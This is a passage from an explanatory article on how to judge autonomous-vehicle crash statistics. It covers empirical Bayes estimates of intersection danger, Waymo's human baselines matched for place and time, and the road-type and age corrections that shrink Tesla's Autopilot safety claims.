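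| 2 | 242 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 550 | 0 | 0.8 |

Crashes fell by 32% at the sites that had started with 30 to 39, while the sites that had started with none went on to have 429 between them. Crashes across all the intersections rose by less than 1%, so the drop at the high-crash sites was not part of a general trend. Some of the drop may have been a real gain in safety, since California's transportation department was investigating high-crash sites in those years and recommending improvements at some of them, but repairs can't explain why crashes rose at the intersections that had started with none.

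The same thing should happen on San Francisco's map. A quarter-mile stretch with a long-run average of 1.5 people killed or severely injured every five years, or 6 per mile, is well below the threshold. But if the deaths and severe injuries occur independently, there will be three or more in 19% of five-year periods, enough to put the stretch on the map. A stretch with a long-run average of 3, or 12 per mile, belongs on the map but will be left off 42% of the time.

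The map changed a good deal between its last two versions. Pardo (2026), in *SF Safe Systems Approach & the 2024 High Injury Network*, reports that 93 miles of the 2022 network stayed, 28.6 miles dropped off and 39.9 miles were added. Both versions use data from 2020 and 2021, so maps based on entirely separate years would probably differ more. Chance may explain some of the changes, but the pandemic also changed traffic and the city rebuilt some streets.

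It is hard to tell how much the rebuilding helped. SFMTA reports that total collisions fell by 52% on part of Townsend Street after it added a separated bikeway and other improvements, and that the street is no longer on the network. The bikeway may well have prevented many crashes, but if the city chose the street because its recent collision count was high, some of the drop would have happened anyway.

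A bad year can also mislead people judging a robotaxi crash. The residents in the invented case at the start counted 12 crashes at their intersection in the past year. If they mentioned that year because it was unusually bad, the long-run yearly average is lower, and so is the number of crashes to expect from a careful driver.

### Combining a site's record with similar sites

The usual remedy is the *empirical Bayes* method, which starts from two pieces of evidence. One is the site's own count, *x*. The other is *m*, the count expected at similar sites over the same period. The estimate is a weighted average of the two:

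**w = 1 / (1 + k m)**

**estimate = w m + (1 − w) x**

Here *k* is the *overdispersion*, a measure of how much danger varies among sites that seem similar. If *k* is zero, the sites are all equally dangerous, so *w* is 1 and a site's own count adds no information. As *k* grows, *w* shrinks and the site's own record gets more weight.

Suppose an intersection with traffic lights had 14 crashes in three years, while similar intersections average 6, and *k* is 0.5. Then *w* = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 6) = 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 = 12 crashes. This is still twice the average for similar intersections, but lower than the 14 crashes recorded.

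*Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990) derives the weight from the mean and variance of the long-run crash frequencies at similar sites. If crashes arrive at random, luck gives the counts a variance equal to their mean, which is 6 here. Real differences between the sites add a variance of *k m*², or 18. Luck therefore accounts for 6 of the total variance of 24, or a quarter. The intersection had 8 more crashes than average, so we should expect three quarters of that excess, or 6 crashes, to last.

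The hard part is deciding which sites are similar. The Highway Safety Manual's *Network Screening* (2009), a chapter of the standard American handbook, suggests grouping intersections by features such as traffic control, number of approaches, surroundings and traffic volume. There is no single correct grouping. Hauer shows why with a "Mr. Smith" who had no accidents in 1984. If we know only that Smith drove in Ontario, the best estimate from similar drivers is 0.061 accidents a year. It rises to 0.084 if we also know that he was 22, and to 0.115 if we also know that he was a man. Most people would also want to know whether he was married, but the province didn't record that. We could avoid the problem by using only Smith's own record, but that would make his expected rate zero, which is correct only for people who don't drive.

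For the invented intersection, a busier comparison group with an average of 10 crashes would give an estimate of 13.3, and a quieter group with an average of 3 would give 9.6. The estimates differ less than the group averages do because the site's own 14 recorded crashes carry more weight. At a site with a short history, the estimate would depend much more on the engineer's choice of group.

English researchers brought the method to road safety in 1981, according to lecture slides by Lord (2021), an instructor at Texas A&M University. Other fields have largely replaced it with fuller Bayesian calculations now that computers can handle them, but it remains very popular among highway engineers.

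The empirical Bayes method also does well in tests. Srinivasan and colleagues ranked intersections in Minnesota by their crashes in 2007–2009 and checked which ones were still among the worst in 2010–2012. Among 855 four-way intersections with stop signs, 16 of the top 20 by empirical Bayes estimate were in the top 20 again, compared with 12 by crash count and 6 by crash rate. Crash rate probably did so badly because one or two chance crashes can give an intersection with little traffic a very high rate.

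This test favours busy places, though, because a busy intersection tends to stay busy, which makes any ranking by number of crashes fairly stable. When the same researchers ranked sites by how far the estimate exceeded the figure for similar sites, only 10 of the 20 stayed on the list. Places that are unusually dangerous for the amount of traffic they carry are harder to find, and those are the places where the danger of the site could excuse a robotaxi crash.

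### From the intersection to the fleet

If a robotaxi fleet drives exactly as well as people, its expected number of crash involvements at the invented intersection is 0.36 a year. The estimate of 12 crashes in three years is 4 a year. If each crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, 7.2 vehicles are involved in crashes each year. The fleet makes 500,000 of the 10 million vehicle entries a year, or 5%, so its expected share is 5% of 7.2.

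Suppose the fleet has two. The table gives the probability of two or more in a year under different beliefs about the site.

| How the site is treated | Human crashes expected in three years | Robotaxi involvements expected per year | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an average intersection | 6 | 0.18 | 1.4% |
| By its empirical Bayes estimate | 12 | 0.36 | 5.1% |
| By its raw count | 14 | 0.42 | 6.7% |

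An analyst who wrongly treated the site as average would think that the fleet had done something with odds of about 1 in 70, and would be inclined to blame the software. With the better estimate, the odds are about 1 in 20. (The estimate is itself uncertain. Its standard deviation is 3 crashes, and moving it up or down by that much gives probabilities between about 3% and 8%.)

The one-in-20 chance is weaker evidence of a fault than it may look because, as with the Mountain View exit, nobody picked this intersection in advance. If the fleet drives through 1,000 intersections like it, about 50 will have two or more robotaxi crashes in a year by chance alone, even if the cars drive exactly as well as people. A reporter who looks for places where robotaxis keep crashing will find dozens.

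Now suppose the fleet is twice as likely to crash as human drivers. It would then have two or more crashes at about 160 of the 1,000 intersections instead of 50. Two or more crashes at any given intersection are therefore about three times as likely with this fleet as with one that matches human drivers, so they are only weak evidence against the software.

The total across the 1,000 intersections is far more informative. An average fleet would have about 360 involvements, give or take about 19, while the bad fleet would have about 720, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

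However, missing police records could explain it. If the police had recorded only half of the human crashes, the correct expectation for an average fleet would also be 720.

### Hard braking as an early sign

Counting near misses is one way to learn more about a site without waiting for police reports. In *From Lagging to Leading*, a study released in January 2026, Google researchers Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used cars connected to Android Auto, Google's software for car displays, to count how often drivers braked hard on each stretch of road. A summary of the work, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), defines hard braking as slowing by more than 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car loses almost 7 mph every second.

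The study covered about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The researchers compared the braking data with ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.7 million in total. Hard braking turned up on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. This is the method's main advantage, because many local roads go years without a recorded crash.

To test whether braking predicts crashes, the team used a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure luck would produce. In simplified form:

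**expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(a + b × log(braking rate) + other features)**

The first three terms are the exposure, and the exponential is the site rate. The other features include road type, number of lanes and whether there is a ramp. The coefficient *b* measures how much hard braking adds after controlling for these.

The coefficient on the logarithm of hard braking was positive and statistically significant in both states, but it was much larger in Virginia (0.23) than in California (0.02). If the logarithm is the natural one, a road with ten times as much hard braking would have about 70% more crashes in Virginia, other things being equal, and only about 5% more in California. With 100,000 segments, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, infrastructure and driving habits may explain the difference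 between the states. The California result gives little support for using hard braking to correct the site rate of a San Francisco intersection.

In the study's best example, a merge between Highways 101 and 880 in the Bay Area, drivers braked hard about 70 times as often as on the average California freeway, and there had been a crash about every six weeks for ten years. Arora and Li argue that the braking data identified the merge without a decade of crash reports. But the paper presents it as the freeway segment with the highest crash rate in the state, so they seem to have chosen it for its crashes. The merge was one of roughly 1,000 California segments in the top 1% for hard braking, and it would be more useful to know how many of the others also had high crash rates.

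The timing also limits the comparison, because the braking data came from September 2025 alone and the crashes from the ten years before. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can only detect conditions that stay much the same for years, such as the layout of a road. It can't show that a rise in hard braking one month predicts crashes the next, which an early warning would need to do.

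For robotaxi crashes, hard-braking data would probably be most useful for choosing similar sites for the empirical Bayes estimate. An intersection with little crash history could be compared with others where people brake hard equally often. The data come from human drivers, so the fleet's own mistakes would not affect them. Judging robotaxis by their own braking would be harder to justify, because a car that brakes hard may be correcting its own mistake or responding well to somebody else's. Arora and Li say their results do not support conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location.

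### Why robotaxi crashes cluster

Another approach is to map the robotaxi crashes themselves. California requires companies to report every crash involving an automated vehicle, so the locations are available. Lord warns that such data are still very limited, which makes them hard to analyse. The greater difficulty is that the map would show crash counts without accounting for how much the fleet drives in each place, which varies widely.

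Suppose a robotaxi fleet does 60% of its driving on the High Injury Network, which makes up 13% of the city's streets, because passengers want to go there. If each mile driven is equally risky on every street, 60% of the fleet's crashes will happen on the network. The network will have ten times as many robotaxi crashes per mile of street as the rest of the city, even though its streets are no more dangerous for the robotaxis.

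The map would also be weak evidence for the company if it blamed the streets for its crashes. Its cars and human drivers could crash in the same places simply because traffic is concentrated there. The 2026 network has about 19 times as many severe and fatal injuries per mile of street as the rest of the city. If it carries half of the city's traffic, it has only about three times as many per mile *driven*.

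The same problem occurs in pedestrian research. Pande and colleagues cite studies in which marked crosswalks appeared to be associated with higher crash rates, probably because more people walk where there are crosswalks and crashes there are reported more reliably. The association is therefore not evidence that removing crosswalks would make a street safer.

A cluster can still be worth investigating. If the fleet crashes at an intersection far more often than its number of entries predicts, and human drivers don't, the software probably handles that intersection badly. If human drivers also crash there unusually often for the amount of traffic, the site is a more likely cause, though the software may also be at fault. Both comparisons require separate exposure figures for the fleet and for human drivers at that intersection.

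Lord and colleagues have proposed modelling how far a vehicle travels before its next crash and comparing automated with conventional vehicles. Unlike a simple crash count, this method accounts for miles driven, and it doesn't require a map of where they were driven. However, it averages over easy and difficult places. A company with detailed records of where its cars have driven can adjust for those differences. Waymo uses such records to reweight human crash rates to the parts of a city where its robotaxis operate.

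## Waymo's human baseline, matched for place and time

Because Waymo's robotaxis go where passengers want to go, they do a larger share of their driving in commercial districts, and on the routes between them, than human drivers do. People crash more often in most of those places, so comparing the robotaxis with the average driver in the county would attribute some of the danger of the streets to the software. To correct for this, Waymo's researchers estimate how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as the robotaxis and, more recently, at the same hours.

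### How the matching works

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, set out the method. All five authors worked for Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, a little over a kilometre across, and then took four steps:

1. Count the human-driven passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets in each cell, using police records from 2022.
2. Estimate the human miles in each cell by multiplying the length of each road by its average daily traffic. If a road crosses several cells, divide its miles among them by length.
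3. Divide the crashes by the miles to get the cell's human crash rate.
4. Average these rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo drove in it.

In one line, with Σ meaning a sum over all cells:

**matched baseline = Σ (Waymo miles × human crash rate) / Σ (Waymo miles)**

The human crash rate in a cell corresponds to the site rate in the simple model at the start. Dividing the fleet's crash rate by the matched baseline gives an estimate of the fleet's driver factor.

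Imagine a city with only two cells.

| | Quiet cell | Busy cell | Weighted human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 8 | |
| Share of human miles | 90% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Share of robotaxi miles | 40% | 60% | 6 |

The city average is 3.5 crashes per million miles, but people who drove where the robotaxis drive would have 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6. A fleet with 5 crashes per million miles therefore has a rate 43% higher than the city average but 17% lower than the matched baseline.

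The example also shows that the method is sensitive to errors in the busy cell, which has 10% of the human miles but 60% of the weight. If the traffic data had missed a fifth of the human miles in that cell, the true human rate there would be 6.4 instead of 8. The matched baseline would fall to about 5, and the fleet would be no better than people. This could happen in practice, because the federal traffic data have no road-by-road figures for local streets. Chen and colleagues scaled up the miles to match the county total, which corrects the average but can still put the missing miles in the wrong cells.

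### What matching did to the baseline

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless miles through June 2024. Matching raised the San Francisco baseline for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, it raised the baseline from 4.31 to 4.91. The table gives the multipliers, which are the matched baseline divided by the county average.

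| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Air bag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Deaths were too rare for the last row to mean much. In Los Angeles, the robotaxis drove in places where human drivers had a third more injury crashes than the county average, but no more serious-injury crashes. A company that applied the injury multiplier to serious injuries there would make its software look better than it was. Perhaps minor injuries are concentrated in dense traffic, while many of the worst crashes happen on faster roads elsewhere.

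Matching can also make Waymo's record look worse. Waymo did most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood where people crash less often than in the rest of the city. The multiplier for those miles was below 1, so comparing the robotaxis with the city average would have made them look too good. The multiplier rose above 1 as the service spread, eventually to the northeast of the city. An early fleet that drove 909,000 miles in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler also had a low multiplier, at 1.01.

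Chen and colleagues could match for time of day only in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016. The robotaxis drove 40.5% of their miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Matching for time alone raised the baseline by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes with an air bag deployment. They could not match for place and time together, so they would have missed a street that is safe at noon but dangerous when the bars close.

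### Adding the hour and the day

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles, through September 2025, with human crashes in 2023 in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 am, at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends.

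People do only 1.5% of their driving in those four hours, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), so an ordinary average crash rate hardly reflects them. Waymo says its fleet does about four times that share of its driving overnight. If the fleet's share is 6% and the human crash rate in those hours is five times the average, those hours alone would raise the matched baseline 18% above the ordinary average.

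Matched for place, day and hour, the human baseline was 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human crash rate, depending on the outcome measured. The robotaxis crashed far less often than this matched baseline.

| Outcome | Waymo compared with the matched baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| Air bag deployed | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

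Without matching within the study area, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be 69% to 75% lower than the human rate. Matching makes the difference larger, but most of it is there without matching.

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than the matched baseline predicts, and that 189 of those (53%) would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. The company's claim that its crash rates were significantly lower in every time window holds for injuries and air bag deployments. For serious or fatal injuries, Scanlon and colleagues report statistically significant reductions only between midnight and 4 am and, on weekdays, between 8 pm and midnight. There were probably too few such crashes at other times to detect a difference.

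### Deaths in 50 urban areas

Waymo's researchers also compared fatal crash rates in the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. On surface streets, Memphis's rate was 8.4 times Boston's. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's, so it is a poor baseline for either city.

Crash rates also varied by road type, with surface streets having 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways across the 50 areas. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) had already built separate baselines for the two.

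Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, calls the company's statements that it is already saving lives "hype". He estimated that, at the deployment rates of the time, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver.

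That pace is out of date, since Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four largest markets in the first half of 2026. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better. It could now drive that far in less than two years, though even one fatal crash would make the test longer. If the human rate were three times as high, 100 million miles would be enough, so how soon Waymo could claim success would depend on the baseline chosen.

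### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo publishes running totals on its *Safety Impact* page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The table shows vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. Waymo matched the human baselines for place but not for time of day.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Matched human rate | Difference |
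|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent than the baseline, and crashes with an air bag deployment 82% less frequent.

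The San Francisco baseline has fallen from 7.47, the figure Waymo gave six months earlier, when the page's data ran through December 2025. If the method stayed the same, the miles the fleet added since then had a baseline of about 5.3, most likely because the service grew in quieter parts of the Bay Area. Keeping the baseline at 7.47 would have made the software look safer just because it was driving on easier streets.

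The variation in the driver factor between cities is harder to explain. Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. If a place multiplied everyone's risk equally, as the simple model assumes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco would be 1.9 instead of 0.67. Perhaps much of what makes San Francisco dangerous for human drivers, such as failing to notice a pedestrian in a crowded street, is less of a problem for a robotaxi. Differences in how police record minor injuries could also contribute. The air bag figures are more consistent, with reductions of 84% in San Francisco and 77% in both Phoenix and Los Angeles.

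The hour-by-hour study's 82% reduction and 359 fewer injury crashes imply a human baseline of about 3.4 injury crashes per million miles. The December 2025 version of the page used a higher baseline, 3.9, for the same four areas, although it didn't adjust for night driving and omitting that adjustment should have made the baseline lower. The difference may be partly because the two used human crashes from different years. The percentage reductions are nearly the same, but baselines from the same research group can evidently differ by more than 10%.

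### Who can check the result

Waymo's employees developed the method, chose the outcomes and made the comparisons. Their papers in peer-reviewed journals include *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, supports the general approach. He said in Waymo's announcement of the 2026 studies that a meaningful assessment "must be context-specific".

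Waymo also publishes its miles, the human miles and the human crashes for every cell, so anyone can repeat the matching for place. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the figures who agreed they would be more credible coming from someone else, but said "no one else has picked up the baton". The insurers' institute, IIHS, has since made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers.

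Outsiders still have to trust Waymo's count of its own miles, and the file of cells does not show when the cars drove in each one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated the miles for its study period by interpolating between totals that Waymo had announced. The estimate was about 116 million, with a range of 100 to 130 million, which put the rate of federally reported crashes between 4.8 and 6.3 per million miles.

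Waymo's competitors do not share their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so nobody can calculate a rate for them, matched or not. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence about robotaxis in general. Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know" to the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*

Waymo raises its human injury baseline to allow for crashes that are never reported to police, which it assumes are 32% of injury crashes, based on a national estimate. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would be about 510 instead of the 841 Waymo reports. The correction is reasonable, but the true share of unreported crashes in these five areas could be higher or lower.

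Records of minor crashes are even less reliable. California police must report a crash to the state only if someone was injured, and some forces report few or none of the others. The San Francisco baseline of 8.08 is therefore probably too low. In June 2025, Waymo changed its page to focus on more severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025).

### Streets and weather inside a cell

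A cell can contain both a six-lane road and a quiet side street. Chen and colleagues would have preferred smaller cells, but police often record crash locations imprecisely and the traffic data lack detail. They suggest that large cells tend to pull the matched baseline towards the county average. In San Francisco and Phoenix, that would usually make the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

However, large cells can also make a fleet look safer than it is. Suppose that the busy cell in the invented city has a main road with 10 human crashes per million miles and side streets with 4. People do two thirds of their driving in the cell on the main road, which gives the cell's rate of 8. The robotaxis do only a third of their driving there on the main road, and people who split their driving the same way would have a rate of 6. The correct baseline for the whole fleet is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6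 = 4.8. The fleet's rate of 5 is therefore 4% worse than that of human drivers, although it seemed 17% better when the baseline used the cell's rate of 8.

To find out whether this happens with real robotaxis, we would need to know how many miles they and human drivers drive on each type of street. The invented fleet lost its lead because the lead was only 17%. For this kind of error to account for an 82% reduction, human drivers on the robotaxis' streets would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the cell averages imply, which seems very unlikely.

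The human baseline is also not matched for weather. Waymo's cars stop operating when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, while the human records include crashes in those conditions. Chen and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody counts human miles by weather, though they say the fleet seldom meets conditions severe enough to stop it. Waymo adds that its cities get little snow, so snow hardly affects either side of the comparison. The effect on the totals is probably small, but investigators have no matched baseline for crashes in storms, one of the cases where they would most want one.

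### Drunk drivers in the baseline

The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Koopman objects to including them, and to including old cars. Streetsblog USA (2026) also called the human driver far too low a standard, and pointed out that crash comparisons miss other dangers, such as robotaxis that block emergency vehicles.

Matching for time of day makes this problem worse. Crash rates rise after midnight partly because more people drive drunk. Other drunk drivers are an environmental hazard that a robotaxi and a sober person would both face. But the baseline also includes crashes that people had because they themselves were drunk, which don't reflect a hazard that the place or hour poses to a competent driver.

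Suppose drivers overall crash at four times the average rate on Saturday nights, and sober drivers at twice the average rate. A fleet that crashes at 2.5 times the average rate on those nights would have a crash rate 38% lower than the matched baseline but 25% higher than that of sober drivers on the same streets. Its owner could attribute crashes to the time of night that a sober driver would have avoided.

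Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect road safety as it is now, so drunk drivers belong in the average. It also says that nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers. Both points are fair. A baseline that includes drunk drivers can show whether a city is better off with robotaxis, but it is a poor standard for an investigator deciding whether a particular robotaxi drove competently.

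Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the matched human rate, so sober drivers would equal it only if they crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver. If impaired drivers drove 2% of the miles and had 20% of the crashes, everyone else would crash at 82% of the average rate, and Waymo's rate would still be 78% lower than theirs.

Waymo addresses the age of human-driven cars by citing a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with the company. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human-driven vehicles overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

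Professional drivers might make a fairer comparison because, like Waymo's cars, they go where passengers want to go. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers, who work in similar urban conditions and whose companies report to the same regulator. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and miles for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

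Empty robotaxis also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes from several companies, 28% caused an injury. The share was 44% when the robotaxi had passengers, compared with 66% for crashes involving human drivers. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

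If Waymo's cars always carried passengers and injuries increased in proportion, the company's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate. Waymo responds that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in air bag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

### From the fleet to a single crash

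Suppose the robotaxi that turned left and broke its passenger's wrist belonged to a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than a matched baseline. The company might cite that figure in its defence. The figure would be good evidence that the fleet as a whole drives well, but it would not show who or what caused the broken wrist.

An average can hide a serious weakness. The invented two-cell fleet, which averages 5 crashes per million miles, might have 1 per million in the busy cell and 11 in the quiet one. Its overall crash rate would still be 17% below its matched baseline, even though in the quiet cell it crashed almost four times as often as human drivers.

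Waymo's results vary by type of crash. At human rates, its cars would have been in 404 intersection crashes with injuries by June 2026. They were in 15, a 96% reduction. For front-to-rear crashes, the reduction was 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. The intersection figure is more relevant to a left turn than the 82% reduction for all types combined, but it doesn't show why any of the 15 crashes happened. Other drivers could have caused all of them, or one unfixed software defect could have. Waymo's totals include crashes regardless of fault, which it calls a legal question.

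The totals also combine all versions of the software. Waymo has been driving about 15 million miles a month. If a bad update had doubled its injury crash rate for one month, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. An investigator who suspects an update should therefore compare crash rates on similar streets before and after it.

The comparison with human drivers also faces a moral objection. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who doubts that companies can excuse deaths and injuries by arguing that human drivers would have caused some anyway. The critic argues that a company testing a new cancer drug cannot escape regulation by pointing out that people would die of cancer during the trial. Schneier finds both this argument and the case for robotaxis compelling.

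## Tesla's miles per crash: a record built on easier roads

Matching usually raised Waymo's human baseline, because its robotaxis drive where people crash more often than average. Tesla's customers use its driving systems mostly on freeways, where people crash less often per mile. Yet for years the company compared its crash rate with an average for all U.S. roads, and so credited its software with some of the safety that came from driving on freeways.

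Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one every 702,000 miles for the country as a whole, according to EVMagz. On those figures, Autopilot went about nine times as far between crashes. The gap was wider a year earlier, at 7.08 million miles against 670,000, as Kothari (2024) reported in *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*.

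### Better overall and worse on every road

The invented table below compares human drivers with an automated system. Each group drives 100 million miles.

| | Freeway | City streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human miles (millions) | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Human crashes | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| System miles (millions) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| System crashes | 135 | 60 | 195 |
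| System crashes per million miles | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.95 |

The system crashes 50% more often than people on both freeways and city streets. Yet overall it has 37% fewer crashes per mile, because it does 90% of its driving on the safer type of road. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Reweighting the human rates to the system's mix of roads, as Waymo does with its cells, gives a baseline of 1.3 crashes per million miles, and the system's rate is 50% higher than that baseline.

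### Goodall's correction for road type and age

Noah Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, tested how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) first compared Teslas on Autopilot with manually driven Teslas, rather than with the US average. The manually driven cars had only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. In Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, the Autopilot group had 43% fewer crashes per mile on average.

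Tesla did not say how many of those miles were on freeways, so Goodall took the split from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways, made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual ones. To estimate how much safer freeways are, he used a study that recorded 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it, counting crashes serious enough to report to the police.

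In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla's figures amount to 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If Autopilot's crash rate off freeways is also 2.01 times its freeway rate, that is about 22 on freeways and 45 elsewhere. Goodall recalculated Autopilot's rate using ordinary drivers' mix of roads, with 28% of miles on freeways, and it rose to 38.6. The manual rate rose only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already had a fairly ordinary mix. Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%.

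The correction for age matters mainly for comparisons with the general public. People aged 55 to 74 made up 47.5% of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey, compared with 27% of licensed drivers. Those under 25, who crash almost three times as often per mile as people in their forties and early fifties, made up 0.7% of owners and 12% of licensed drivers. Adjusting for the national mix of ages raised Tesla's Autopilot and manual crash rates alike, by about 11%, so the 10% difference between them remained.

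That 10% is uncertain. After the correction for road type, Autopilot did worse than manual driving in two of the eleven quarters. The 10% also depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which comes from a much broader class of crashes than Tesla's count. Tesla included only crashes in which an air bag or another active restraint deployed. In the study of 3,500 drivers, air bag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere. That would leave nothing to correct, but the study had only about nine such crashes.

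According to a better figure that Tesla has since published, its manually driven cars had about 3.5 times as many air bag crashes per mile off the highway as on it in 2025. With 3.5 in place of 2.01, Goodall's method would show Autopilot to be about a third worse than manual driving. This calculation mixes data from different years and different definitions of a highway, so it is better evidence that Goodall's 10% is uncertain than that Autopilot is less safe.

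The data had other problems. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall (2023) writes that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022, partly because it had counted some crash reports twice.

### Older cars and milder crashes in the US average

Teslas have much of their crash-rate advantage over the US average even without Autopilot. For 2022, the company reported 1.53 crashes per million miles for the average American vehicle and 0.18 for Teslas on Autopilot, according to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023). Teslas driven without Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) had a rate of 0.68, less than half the national figure. The cars, their owners and the way Tesla counts crashes presumably explain most of that gap.

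Tesla's chief financial officer claimed in July 2025 that the company's driving software was ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, to check the comparison behind such claims. Tesla had counted its own crashes only when air bags deployed, but the federal figure included every crash in which a vehicle was towed. When Benedetti counted only air bag crashes on both sides, which the federal data also identified, the factor of ten fell to about three.

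Benedetti pointed out that even the figure of three does not isolate the effect of the software. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, and most carmakers have added features such as blind-spot monitoring in recent years. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

Tesla publicly defends its method. To get the US average, it divides all the miles driven in the country by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes, which it considers the closest available match for its own "major collisions". The main alternative, a sample of all police-reported crashes, consists mostly of crashes with only property damage. Tesla notes that police never hear of many crashes, which would make the US average look too safe. It also counts crashes regardless of fault, and said in its 2020 report that another vehicle had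 hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes.

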